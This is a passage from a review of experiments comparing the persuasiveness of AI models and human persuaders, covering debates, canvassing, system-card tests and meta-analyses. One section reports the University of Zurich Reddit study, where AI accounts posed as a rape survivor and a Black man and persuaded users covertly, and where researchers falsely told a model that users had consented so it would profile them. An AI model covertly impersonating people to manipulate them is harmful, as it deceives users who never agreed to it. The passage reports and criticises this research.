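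An experiment could separate these explanations by asking the same model for 300-word replies with either three claims or ten. In *Just the Facts*, banning evidence reduced persuasiveness far more than shortening replies did, which suggests that having some relevant evidence matters more than having as much as possible. Liu and colleagues favoured confident wording as the explanation for Claude's lead in the quiz, but it did not account for AI's advantage over the experts.

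### Whether limiting the AI makes the contest fairer

A debater might object that the unconstrained contest measured typing speed, since nobody can type 294 words in a second and champion debaters are not necessarily fast typists. On this view, the contest with the constrained AI is fairer because both sides had the same space and time. In that contest, the best-prepared humans were as persuasive as the AI.

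But no campaign would make its chatbot wait a minute and a half before answering. A language model is useful partly because it can instantly recall relevant facts and put them into clear paragraphs. The unconstrained result is therefore the relevant one for predicting what happens when organizations use AI to persuade people in writing, while the constrained result helps explain the AI's advantage and predict where it might shrink.

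The experiment also slowed the human persuaders. The website disabled copying and pasting to prevent them from using AI-generated text, and they could not type while they waited for an answer, so they had to write every message from scratch during the conversation. Campaign volunteers who text voters can paste passages from a script that colleagues have written and tested. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions may have held people back. Debaters with prepared paragraphs might have closed part of the gap, and an experiment could allow these while still excluding AI-written text.

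Speech would change the contest more. The debaters typed about 34 words per minute, whereas people commonly speak at around 150. In 95 seconds, a debater could say about 240 words, not far below the length of an AI reply. A talking AI would also have to speak slowly enough for people to follow. If the AI's advantage comes from producing more words in the same time, much of it should disappear in telephone or face-to-face conversations, where tone of voice and rapport could also help human persuaders.

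No one spoke in these experiments, so this remains a prediction. The researchers cite two results that suggest changing the medium may have only a limited effect. Political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text, and attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. People may listen to a friend, a doctor or a local councillor because they already trust them, and a chatbot would have to compete with that trust. Outside a paid study, the persuader must also first get someone to spend 14 minutes on a political conversation. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organization Forethought, that AI probably does not yet outperform professionals outside the lab. Linch's definition of persuasion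 includes building relationships, attracting attention and influencing large audiences, and these experiments tested none of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that turning the ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

Campaigns in the United States send billions of text messages per election cycle, and volunteers use special platforms to hold two-way conversations with voters they don't know. The experiments resemble this work more closely than they resemble doorstep canvassing.

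### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting the people being persuaded donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation and keep the rest. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers chose this cause because the canvassers knew it best. The canvassers again earned £140 per hour and competed for the same prizes.

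The AI was Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier research had found that conversations full of information are effective at changing opinions but less effective at getting people to take political action. The researchers therefore told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve instead.

Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, Claude raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. Each point was worth one penny, so an average conversation brought in about 21 extra pence with Claude and 7 with a canvasser. An earlier version of the paper reported effects of 17.2 and 6.4 points, with a difference of 10.8 (95% CI 6.4 to 15.1).

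Hackenburg and colleagues summarize the result by saying that AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. This ratio is much less certain than the difference between the two effects, because the canvassers' effect was small and imprecisely estimated. In the earlier version, the interval for their effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 points. Claude would have been around ten times as effective as the canvassers if their true effect was 2 points, but less than twice as effective if it was 12.

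According to the earlier version, Claude persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did (by 6.0 points), and its donors also gave more (by 12.9 points). The first comparison is between randomly assigned groups. The second is less reliable because it includes only people who chose to donate, and Claude may have persuaded a different kind of person to do so.

Persuadees rated Claude above the canvassers on seven possible reasons for giving, including emotional appeal and anticipated regret, although its instructions covered only one of the seven. They also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, which goes against the expectation that people always come across as warmer. But Claude scored higher on all 14 questions, so the ratings might partly reflect a good general impression rather than 14 separate strengths.

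The money came from a small bonus paid by the researchers. The AppcoUK team's past donors had given an average of about £36 each of their own money, and the canvassers had not raised those donations through typed messages. Someone who gives away 60 pence of a bonus may still refuse to set up a monthly payment. The experiment shows that AI's advantage can extend from survey answers to a real choice about money, at least when the sum is tiny and the appeal is in writing.

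### What remained months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all persuadees to a follow-up survey. The median time since the conversation was ten months for the first two experiments and about five months for the other two. Earlier follow-ups had shown how long the effects of AI persuasion lasted but had included no human persuaders for comparison.

| Persuasive effect on opinions, pp | Immediately | At follow-up | Share remaining |
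|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

Most of the effect had disappeared for both, and AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The shares in the last column suggest that AI persuasion lasts longer, but the effects are so close to zero that a change of half a point would alter the shares greatly. When people who had talked with Claude or a canvasser about Save the Children received a new £1 bonus, the conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

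The follow-up was not preregistered and includes only the participants who returned. But its results are plausible given the *Levers* study, in which about 40% of the effect remained after one month. Both studies' effects on policy opinions faded much faster than the effects of the conspiracy dialogues.

Rapid fading matters less when people act soon after the conversation. A campaign that talks to voters in the last week before an election needs the effect to last only until they vote, and a charity needs it to last only until the payment goes through. Changing public opinion slowly would require repeated conversations, and no one has yet tested whether their effects add up or weaken with repetition.

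### Llama 3.1 in Oxford-style debates

A different study found that experienced debaters and AI performed about equally well. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, compete against 20 experienced human debaters. They held 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion in front of an audience. Each debate had six turns. Five raters, who did not know which side was the AI, then read each debate, chose a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

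Llama won 51.2% of the time and came sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. If the five verdicts on each of the 100 debates were independent, the 95% interval for its win rate would run from about 47% to 56%. Verdicts on the same debate are likely to be similar, so the true uncertainty is greater. The result is consistent with a small advantage for either side.

The model generally scored higher than people on aspects of presentation such as clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most questions of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing the arguments were.

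The two studies measured different things, so their results are compatible. In the policy conversations, the AI spoke directly with the person it was trying to persuade, and nobody argued for the other side. In the Oxford-style debates, a trained opponent could attack a weak argument or a doubtful fact before the raters gave their verdict. Making many claims may be less useful against someone who can challenge them. Llama 3.1 was also older than most of the models that faced the champions in the policy conversations, which may explain some of the difference.

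Belluzzo and colleagues also asked the raters for their own opinions before and after reading the debates. Raters' opinions tended to shift towards the side they had named as the winner, whether that side was Llama or a person. This suggests that verdicts and opinions are related, but raters may have named a side the winner because they had come to agree with it. A win rate near 50% shows that Llama could debate about as well as its human opponents, but it doesn't measure how many points Llama would have moved someone's opinion in a conversation.

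## Developers' own persuasion tests and a field experiment on Reddit

AI companies test how persuasive their own models are, mainly to judge how much harm the models could do. They have access that outsiders lack, for example to versions of a model that do not yet refuse political requests. But they also choose which results to publish, usually without peer review, in blog posts or system cards (documents about a model's abilities and risks). Anthropic and OpenAI have compared their models with people in written arguments, spoken conversations and replies to Reddit posts.

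### Written arguments

Anthropic published its test in April 2024 as *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. It covered 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, with two opposing claims on each. For each of the 56 claims, three lay participants each wrote an argument of about 250 words, knowing that the most persuasive author would earn a bonus. Claude models wrote arguments of the same length from four prompts, one of which allowed them to make up facts and sources.

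Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument. Human-written arguments changed ratings the most on average, but not significantly more than those by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Within each size class, newer Claude models were more persuasive than older ones.

The test could have missed a small difference. Three readers rated each argument, which gives about 500 ratings of human arguments and 670 of Opus arguments if the model wrote one per claim and prompt. Most readers changed their position by 0 or 1 points. If these changes had a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 0.12 points either way, equivalent to 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

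People in Anthropic's control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their views. This suggests that readers did not simply agree with whatever they read. But the control group does not show how much support for a space policy would have changed without an argument, so the scores are not persuasive effects in the usual sense. The comparison between Claude and people is still fair, because neither side's scores are adjusted for such changes.

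OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* describes a test against a more demanding baseline, articles on political topics by professional writers. GPT-4o wrote articles and also acted as a chatbot. Overall, it did not change opinions more than the professionals' articles did, but it exceeded them in three of 12 comparisons. OpenAI gives no effect sizes and does not explain what it counted as exceeding. If a higher average was enough, the professionals did better in most comparisons, but if the difference had to be statistically significant, three is more than chance would be likely to produce.

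These results agree with the academic experiments on written messages, where models roughly matched survey workers and a small group of political consultants. No test in this group that measured opinions found AI-written text clearly more persuasive overall than text by amateurs or professionals. However, all of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Anthropic's older models were less persuasive than people, but Bai and colleagues found that GPT-3, an earlier and weaker model, did about as well as survey workers. The topics could explain this conflict. Few readers change their minds about guns whatever they read, so a good argument has little more effect than a bad one, but the quality of an argument may matter more on a topic like space exploration. The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because Bai's data were consistent with AI messages being only about half as persuasive as human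 ones.

The two studies also conflict on fabrication. Anthropic's most persuasive prompt was the one that let Claude make things up, but in the *Levers* study, telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. Anthropic's prompt explicitly invited Claude to invent statistics and sources, so it may have produced more specific evidence than the other three prompts. The models in the *Levers* study were already making many factual claims, so permission to invent them may have added little. Neither study tested the effect of the amount of evidence separately from the effect of its truth.

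### Spoken conversations

The champion debaters and canvassers typed their messages, so those experiments don't show how persuasive AI is when it speaks. OpenAI's voice test gives some evidence, but only for a model from 2024.

OpenAI tested how far GPT-4o and people could shift the party preferences of more than 3,800 Americans in a hypothetical election. The participants lived in states where one party was expected to win the Senate race comfortably, which presumably reduced the risk of affecting a real election. Some listened to an audio clip by GPT-4o or a person, and others had a conversation with one of them. The AI clips had 78% of the human clips' effect, and the AI conversations had 65% of the human conversations' effect.

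OpenAI reports these ratios without the underlying effects or confidence intervals. If it divided 3,800 people evenly among five groups, including a control group, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 2 points. If human conversations moved people by 4 points and AI conversations by 65% as much, or 2.6 points, the gap of 1.4 points would not be significant. So the result is evidence against a large AI lead in speech, but weaker evidence that people were more persuasive.

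The typed conversations gave different results. GPT-4 without personal data did about as well as its human opponents in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, and Hackenburg and colleagues included ChatGPT-4o among the models that on average beat every group of people they tested. Several differences could explain why GPT-4o did worse in OpenAI's test:

- **Medium.** GPT-4o could not present its listener with several hundred words at once, as the AI persuaders in the typed conversations did.
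- **Model.** OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o. In the *Levers* study, a newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one.
- **Prompt.** Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to rely on facts and evidence. OpenAI does not describe its instructions.
- **Human baseline.** OpenAI describes the human partner only as "another human", who could have been a skilled persuader or a layperson.

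The choice of outcome measure is a less convincing explanation. Party preference may be harder to change than an opinion on the pension age, but that should reduce the human effect as well as the AI's. The medium and the model version seem the most likely causes, but their effects cannot be separated using the published results. Randomly assigning the same human persuaders and the same model to speech or typing could separate them.

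One week later, OpenAI measured an effect of 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips, both close to zero. Participants heard the opposing arguments in a debriefing after this second survey, so the debriefing cannot have caused the decline. The effects in the *Levers* study also faded, but about 40% remained after a month. OpenAI did not publish its immediate effects in the same units as its later ones, so nobody can calculate what share remained.

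### OpenAI's test with replies from ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView is a Reddit community, founded in 2013, where people post an opinion they hold and others try to change their mind. If a reply leads the poster to reconsider or modify their view, the poster awards its author a delta (∆), the mathematical symbol for change. Users' deltas appear next to their names and are considered an honour.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes a test based on old posts from the forum. One poster argued that guests should take off their shoes by default. OpenAI collected "persuasive human responses" to such posts and had its models reply to the same posts. Human raters then saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,000 ratings.

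The result is a percentile, which OpenAI defines as the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-4o, o1, an early version of o1 and the smaller o1-mini all scored about 80% to 90%. OpenAI reserved "clear superhuman performance" for results above 95%. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* gives the same range for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini.

How impressive this result is depends on how OpenAI chose the human replies, which it does not explain in detail in the cards. If all of them had earned deltas, the models outscored replies that had changed someone's mind, but if OpenAI used a looser standard, some of the replies the models beat may have been hasty or careless. The five-step scale must also have produced many ties, and OpenAI does not say in the cards how it counted them.

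A high percentile does not measure how much more the AI replies would change opinions than human replies would. Each case in the invented example below has five human replies and one AI reply, and the numbers show how many points each reply moves its readers. In every case, the AI reply beats four of the five human replies.

| Case | Five human replies, pp | Human average, pp | AI reply, pp | AI's advantage over the human average, pp |
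|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies are all similar | 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 0.1 |
| Most human replies are weak | 1, 2, 3, 4, 15 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| One human reply is outstanding | 1, 1, 1, 1, 16 | 4 | 2 | −2 |

The AI is at the 80th percentile in all three cases, but its advantage ranges from 7 points to −2. A percentile depends only on the order of the replies, not the distances between them. This problem arises even if raters correctly rank the replies by their effect on opinion, which they may not do.

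If AI and human ratings both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the percentile implies a gap between their average ratings of √2 × *z* standard deviations, where *z* is the standard normal value at that percentile. For 80%, *z* is 0.84 and the gap is 1.2 standard deviations; for 90%, *z* is 1.28 and the gap is 1.8. Converting this gap in ratings into percentage points of opinion change would require knowing how much further readers' opinions move when a reply scores one point higher, which OpenAI did not measure.

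The 64.4% figure from the GPT-4 debates is also a probability of winning a comparison, but it refers to the debaters' own opinions. Those opinions vary for many reasons unrelated to the opponent's text, so even a much better argument will often lose such a comparison. The gap between 64.4% and 80% to 90% therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models were more persuasive than GPT-4.

OpenAI's results for GPT-4o are mixed. Raters usually preferred its replies to those of Reddit users, but its articles and chatbots changed opinions no more than professionals' articles did. Both tests nominally used the same model, so the difference is more likely due to the human baseline or the outcome measured. Both could matter, since forum users write for fun and readers can rate an argument highly without changing their minds. Academic studies with raters also give mixed results. Palmer and Spirling's crowd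 workers rated unlabelled AI arguments at least as highly as human ones, but Llama 3.1 won only about half of its debates.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories that it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

Researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* in March 2026. Testing for harmful manipulation differs from comparing a model's persuasiveness with people's, because a model can manipulate someone harmfully even if a skilled person could do it better.

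### The University of Zurich experiment

OpenAI's raters judged replies meant to change other people's views. Researchers from the University of Zurich instead tested AI replies on the posters themselves, without telling them. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. They described the results in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), while the experiment was still running.

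Each comment went through several steps:

1. A model filtered out posts that could not be answered without knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers' system randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three arms, while balancing topics and reading difficulty across the arms.
3. The models for that arm wrote 16 possible replies.
4. Another model compared the replies in pairs, in a knockout tournament.
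5. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it after a delay of usually about 15 minutes.

The first two arms in the table used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The last column gives the share of comments that earned a delta, directly or in the exchange that followed.

| Arm | What was special about the replies | Comments that earned a delta (95% CI) |
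|---|---|---|
| Generic | The models saw only the post | 16.8% (12% to 23%) |
| Personalization | The models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as another model had guessed them from up to 100 earlier posts and comments | 18.0% (13% to 25%) |
| Community-aligned | The researchers had trained GPT-4o further on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% (5% to 14%) |
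| Human baseline | Ordinary users' direct replies to posts | 2.7% (2% to 3%) |

According to the draft, the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The draft also reports that the personalized replies earned deltas at a higher rate than 99% of users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and 98% of the "experts" among them, who had already collected at least 30 deltas. These percentiles aren't comparable to OpenAI's, because they rank people by their average success, while OpenAI's ranks single replies by their ratings.

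The researchers assigned posts to the three AI arms at random, so those arms can be compared with each other. The rate was 1.2 percentage points higher with personal data, and the 95% interval was about −7 to 10 if each arm had about 159 posts. The experiment was far too small to detect a gain from personalization like the one the *Levers* study found. The profiles were also guesses that nobody had checked with the posters.

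The community-aligned model did about 8 points worse than the generic ones (interval roughly 0.5 to 15). Training on successful human comments evidently did not help GPT-4o and may have made it less persuasive. But in the generic arm, two other models could also supply the winning reply, so the training may not be the only cause of the difference.

It is uncertain how much the tournament helped. Anthropic had found that models' scores of persuasive texts did not match human judgments well. The Zurich researchers used newer models but had no arm that posted a reply chosen at random from the 16.

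### The missing human arm

The experiment did not randomly assign posts to human commenters. The human baseline consists of comments that users wrote on posts they chose themselves, so the gap between 2.7% and 18% may reflect more than persuasiveness.

The baseline is plausible, since *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling on ChangeMyView, found deltas on 2.3% of comments in a smaller sample. The rate can be low even if people on the forum often change someone's mind, because each post draws many comments. In the data that *Change My View?* (2026) analyses, 3,051 posts attracted 293,297 comments, or about 96 each. If a poster gets 70 direct replies and awards two deltas, the rate is under 3%, although people changed that poster's mind twice.

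The AI's comments faced the same crowding as everyone else's, so crowding alone does not give the AI an advantage. But the human average includes many comments that were only a few quick lines, or that arrived after the poster had changed their mind or stopped reading. The AI always sent the best of 16 full replies, usually early. The draft reports that the results held after adjusting for how soon a comment appeared, and comparing the AI with active and expert users also removes some of the least serious commenters. On the other hand, people can choose posts on subjects they know well, which would favour them.

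The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on. This exclusion raised the AI's success rate if posters were more likely to delete a post when nobody had convinced them. Even if none of the 583 deleted posts had led to a delta, the overall AI rate would fall from about 15% to 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human baseline.

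That extreme case is unlikely. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas in total, but the rates in the draft imply only about 70 deltas on the 478 posts. Some of the remaining deltas probably came from deleted posts, though posters can award more than one delta and the two counts may cover different periods.

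The AI accounts also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another posed as a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. Claims of personal experience can be persuasive, and strangers on a forum cannot check them. Human commenters can lie too, but presumably most don't. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of AI writing and invented identities, and no arm tested the writing alone.

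A delta is also a limited measure of persuasion. *Change My View?* notes that only the original poster awards it and that it probably misses smaller changes of opinion. Posters have also chosen to invite disagreement, unlike most voters. Delta rates, like OpenAI's percentile, cannot be converted into percentage points on an opinion scale.

The draft is reasonable evidence that AI-written comments can often earn deltas in a real forum whose users haven't been told that AI is involved. This complements laboratory studies, whose participants know they are in an experiment. Like OpenAI's test, the draft favours AI over ordinary forum users, but its evidence for a three- to sixfold advantage is much weaker. To test that claim, researchers could ask experienced forum users to reply to randomly assigned posts within the same time, with the consent of everyone involved.

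### Consent and the decision not to publish

Neither the posters, the forum's moderators nor Reddit knew about the experiment while it was running. ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators only in March 2025, and the moderators told the community in a post in April. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, preserves the post as *META* (2025).

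In their message to the moderators, the researchers apologized for breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They stressed that posters on the forum ask for arguments against their views, and that a researcher had checked every comment. The false survivor's story had passed this check. When they had a model guess posters' personal details, the researchers falsely told it that the users had given informed consent. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces these instructions.

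The moderators replied that people come to the forum to talk to other people and had not agreed to be studied. They filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to advise against publication. They also accused the researchers of switching from the "values based arguments" that the ethics commission had approved to personalized ones without consulting it again. They contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's test, which had used stored posts from the same forum and deceived no one on it. However, that test cannot show whether a reply would have changed the poster's mind.

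Outside researchers also criticized the experiment. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that users would no longer trust that they were talking to people, and the forum depends on that trust.

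Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, described the experiment as "improper and highly unethical". He announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers, and Reddit banned the accounts. According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, but the moderators' post mentions that Reddit had already removed some of the accounts. Reddit told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that it had identified most of them before the disclosure.

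The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but the university at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. After the public criticism, it told 404 Media that it would investigate. It said the ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The committee planned stricter reviews in future, including coordination with online communities before an experiment starts.

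The researchers then decided not to publish and withdrew public access to the draft, but Retraction Watch had kept a copy. That short, anonymous draft, written before the experiment ended, remains the main source for the results.

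## Where the experiments agree and where they differ

The table lists the main experiments that compared AI with human persuaders and measured opinions, answers or donations. In most, the human persuaders wrote messages or typed in a chat. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) instead compared chatbots with persuasive videos made by people. A positive difference in the last column means the AI was more persuasive.

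| Experiment | Year | Model | Human baseline | Format | Outcome | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | 2021 | GPT-3 | Covert propaganda | Static message | Agreement with a thesis | −3.9 pp |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | Survey workers | Static message | Policy support | +0.3 and −0.5 pp, not significant |
| Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues | 2023 | GPT-4 | Eight Democratic consultants | Static message | Agreement with a position | +0.8 pp on left-wing positions, +4.6 pp on right-wing ones |
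| Salvi and colleagues | 2023–24 | GPT-4 | Lay debaters | Short debate | Agreement, 1 to 5 | Odds +22%, not significant; +81% with personal data |
| Anthropic | 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Lay writers | Static message | Support for a claim, 1 to 7 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | 2024 | GPT-4o | Professional writers | Static message, dialogue | Political opinions | Ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons |
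| OpenAI | 2024 | GPT-4o | People of unstated skill | Speech | Party preference | 65% to 78% of the human effect |
| Chen and colleagues | 2024–25 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | A teacher's video, campaign advertisements | Dialogue against video | Policy support, 1 to 5 | +0.01 points, not significant; −0.06 points |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Survey workers with a bonus | Dialogue | Quiz answers | +7.6 pp |
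| Hackenburg and colleagues | 2025–26 | Six models | Laypeople, canvassers, champion debaters | Dialogue | Policy opinions | +4.1 to +8.2 pp; 0.0 pp with short, slow replies |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Canvassers | Dialogue | Share of £1 donated | +14.7 pp |

AI and human writers have mostly been about equally persuasive in static messages. The clear exception is that GPT-4 was more persuasive than Democratic consultants who had to argue for right-wing positions. All the other clear AI leads come from typed dialogues. AI had no lead in OpenAI's test of speech or against the videos.

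Chen and colleagues ran their first experiment with 5,198 Americans in December 2024. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The researchers chose this video because earlier research had found it very persuasive. Others discussed the same policy with Claude, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video. Claude raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

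The second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The advertisements moved average ratings slightly further than a newer Claude model did (*P* = 0.018), but the share of people who supported the policies was the same for both.

### Pooled results

In December 2025, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel published *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, which combined such results to test whether language models or people are more persuasive on average. They searched five databases and found 112 distinct records, but only seven studies met their criteria. These studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 effect sizes.

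The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the AI and human averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The pooled estimate was 0.02 in favour of AI (95% CI −0.048 to 0.093). If ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 30 points, that is a difference of 0.6 points (95% CI −1.4 to 2.8).

Although AI and people were about equally persuasive on average, about 76% of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true difference in a new experiment could easily lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.25 standard deviations, which would put AI anywhere from 6 points behind people to 7 or 8 points ahead.

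Hölbling and colleagues then tested whether the model family, the format (static message or dialogue) and the subject (politics, health or other) could explain the variation. None was significant on its own, but together the three features explained about 82% of the variation between studies. In this combined analysis, AI did better relative to people in dialogues than in static messages, and better on health than on politics.

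The 82% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the three features require five coefficients, plus one for the baseline, and there were only 12 estimates. In an ordinary regression with 12 data points, five columns of random numbers would explain 45% of the variation on average. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their model may overfit, meaning it may describe chance patterns in these particular studies.

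Their list of studies shows how serious the problem is. Each of the seven has its own combination of model family, format and subject, so a model with six coefficients can come close to reproducing almost any set of seven study averages. Some of its results are also implausible:

- It rates GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as more persuasive than GPT-4, relative to people. But GPT-4's only static messages in the data were health stories, from an experiment by Chu and Liu. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how those stories did against GPT-3's vaccine messages, which participants had only rated for effectiveness.
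- The coefficients predict that Claude should do slightly worse than people in a quiz dialogue (0.442 − 0.271 − 0.236 = −0.07). In the real quiz, people followed Claude's advice significantly more often.

The three features may well matter, but this analysis cannot show how much each one does.

The literature search ended on 22 May 2025, before the experiments with champion debaters and canvassers began. With the same standard deviation of 30 points, AI's leads of 4.1 to 8.2 points in those experiments equal about 0.14 to 0.27 standard deviations. All of these leads are above the pooled interval, so the average of 0.02 summarizes research up to early 2025 and is a poor guide to how persuasive newer models are in long dialogues.

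A pooled analysis from July 2026 does find an advantage for AI, but it is weak evidence. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a system of AI agents search for studies, extract the results and combine them. The system estimated *g* at 0.143 (95% CI 0.059 to 0.226) from 20 effect sizes in eight studies. The researchers wanted to test the system, and two of them, Maier and Feuerriegel, had also worked on the earlier meta-analysis.

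The higher estimate does not show that AI had become more persuasive. Five of the eight studies were also in the earlier analysis. The system also accepted comparisons with control messages that no human persuader had written, and it wrongly included a study of which messages people preferred. Taherinezhad and colleagues consider the two pooled estimates broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, but 0.20 is larger than either estimate, and only one of the two analyses found a significant difference between AI and people.

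### Human baseline, format and model

The choice of human persuaders clearly matters within a single experiment, where AI's lead was twice as large over random laypeople as over coached debaters. But across experiments, AI's lead does not shrink as the human persuaders become more skilled or better paid. GPT-3 only tied with survey workers competing for one $100 prize, while Claude Opus 4.6 easily beat canvassers who earned £140 an hour. Those two experiments also used different models and formats, and no experiment randomly assigned different rates of pay.

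Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that the expert persuaders lost because they tried to compete with AI on facts. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which people relied on facts, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points (95% CI 4.4 to 7.6).

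AI is more persuasive in dialogue than in a static message, by about 3 points in the *Levers* study. None of the experiments in the table tested both AI and people in both formats, so they can't show whether dialogue helps AI more than it helps people. The chatbots that were compared with videos used dialogue but were not more persuasive than the videos. One possible reason is their instructions, which came largely from the training of door-to-door canvassers and had Claude listen actively, acknowledge emotions and build rapport by showing vulnerability. In the *Levers* study, a similar approach was less persuasive than simply telling the model to persuade.

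Newer models have generally done better, but the model alone cannot explain why results differ between experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, tied with the teacher's video in December 2024 and beat paid survey workers in the quiz two months later. When Hölbling and colleagues added studies to their analysis in order of date, AI started out slightly behind people and gradually caught up. They point out that the later studies also used more dialogue and personalization, so better models may not be the reason.

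### Length of reply

Four comparisons suggest that AI's lead depends on how much it may write:

| Comparison | AI text | Human text | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without personal data, lay debaters | One or two sentences per stage | Longer | Not significant |
| AI at human length and speed, coached debaters | 55 words per reply | 59 words per reply | 0.0 pp |
| Claude, paid quiz persuaders | 29 words per message | 13 words per message | 7.6 pp |
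| AI without limits, coached debaters | 294 words per reply | 59 words per reply | 4.1 pp |

AI was clearly ahead in the two cases where it wrote at least twice as much as its opponents. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at a time and roughly matched lay debaters. Two years later, newer models that had to write at human length and speed matched coached experts. The result with videos also fits this pattern, since Claude typed only about 260 to 280 words in a typical conversation, compared with about 1,900 for the AI without limits in its conversations with people it tried to persuade about policy.

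This pattern suggests that length may matter, but nobody ran the GPT-4 debates with longer replies, and GPT-4 might have done no better with three paragraphs. The estimate behind its tie with lay debaters is also imprecise, and GPT-4 was ahead under the same length limit when it had personal data. The two ties come from experiments that also used different models, opponents, countries and tasks.

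Length cannot fully explain the difference either. The newer AI would probably have beaten random laypeople even with short, slow replies, whereas GPT-4 showed no clear lead over them. Newer models may be more persuasive with the same number of words, or the structured debates may have hidden an advantage that GPT-4 would have had in free conversation.

Longer replies may help mainly because they leave room for more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of claims and the number of words into the same statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. Human persuaders who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive. Long, fast replies might also help by giving people less time to think of counterarguments. Researchers could separate the effects of length and model by giving an older and a newer model the same limits in the same conversations,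 and comparing each with laypeople and experts.

### Objections to all the experiments

Random assignment partly addresses most objections to these experiments, because a problem that inflates the human and AI effects equally cannot create a lead for either side. Random assignment doesn't help if the problem favours one side.

Paying participants for their attention might contribute to AI's lead in typed dialogues. That lead seems to depend on long replies, and someone who is not being paid may not read 294 words from a chatbot. The best evidence against this is that persuadees in the policy conversations could stop after the second turn but typically stayed for six. However, they were also in a paid study, and may be less patient with messages they receive in everyday life.

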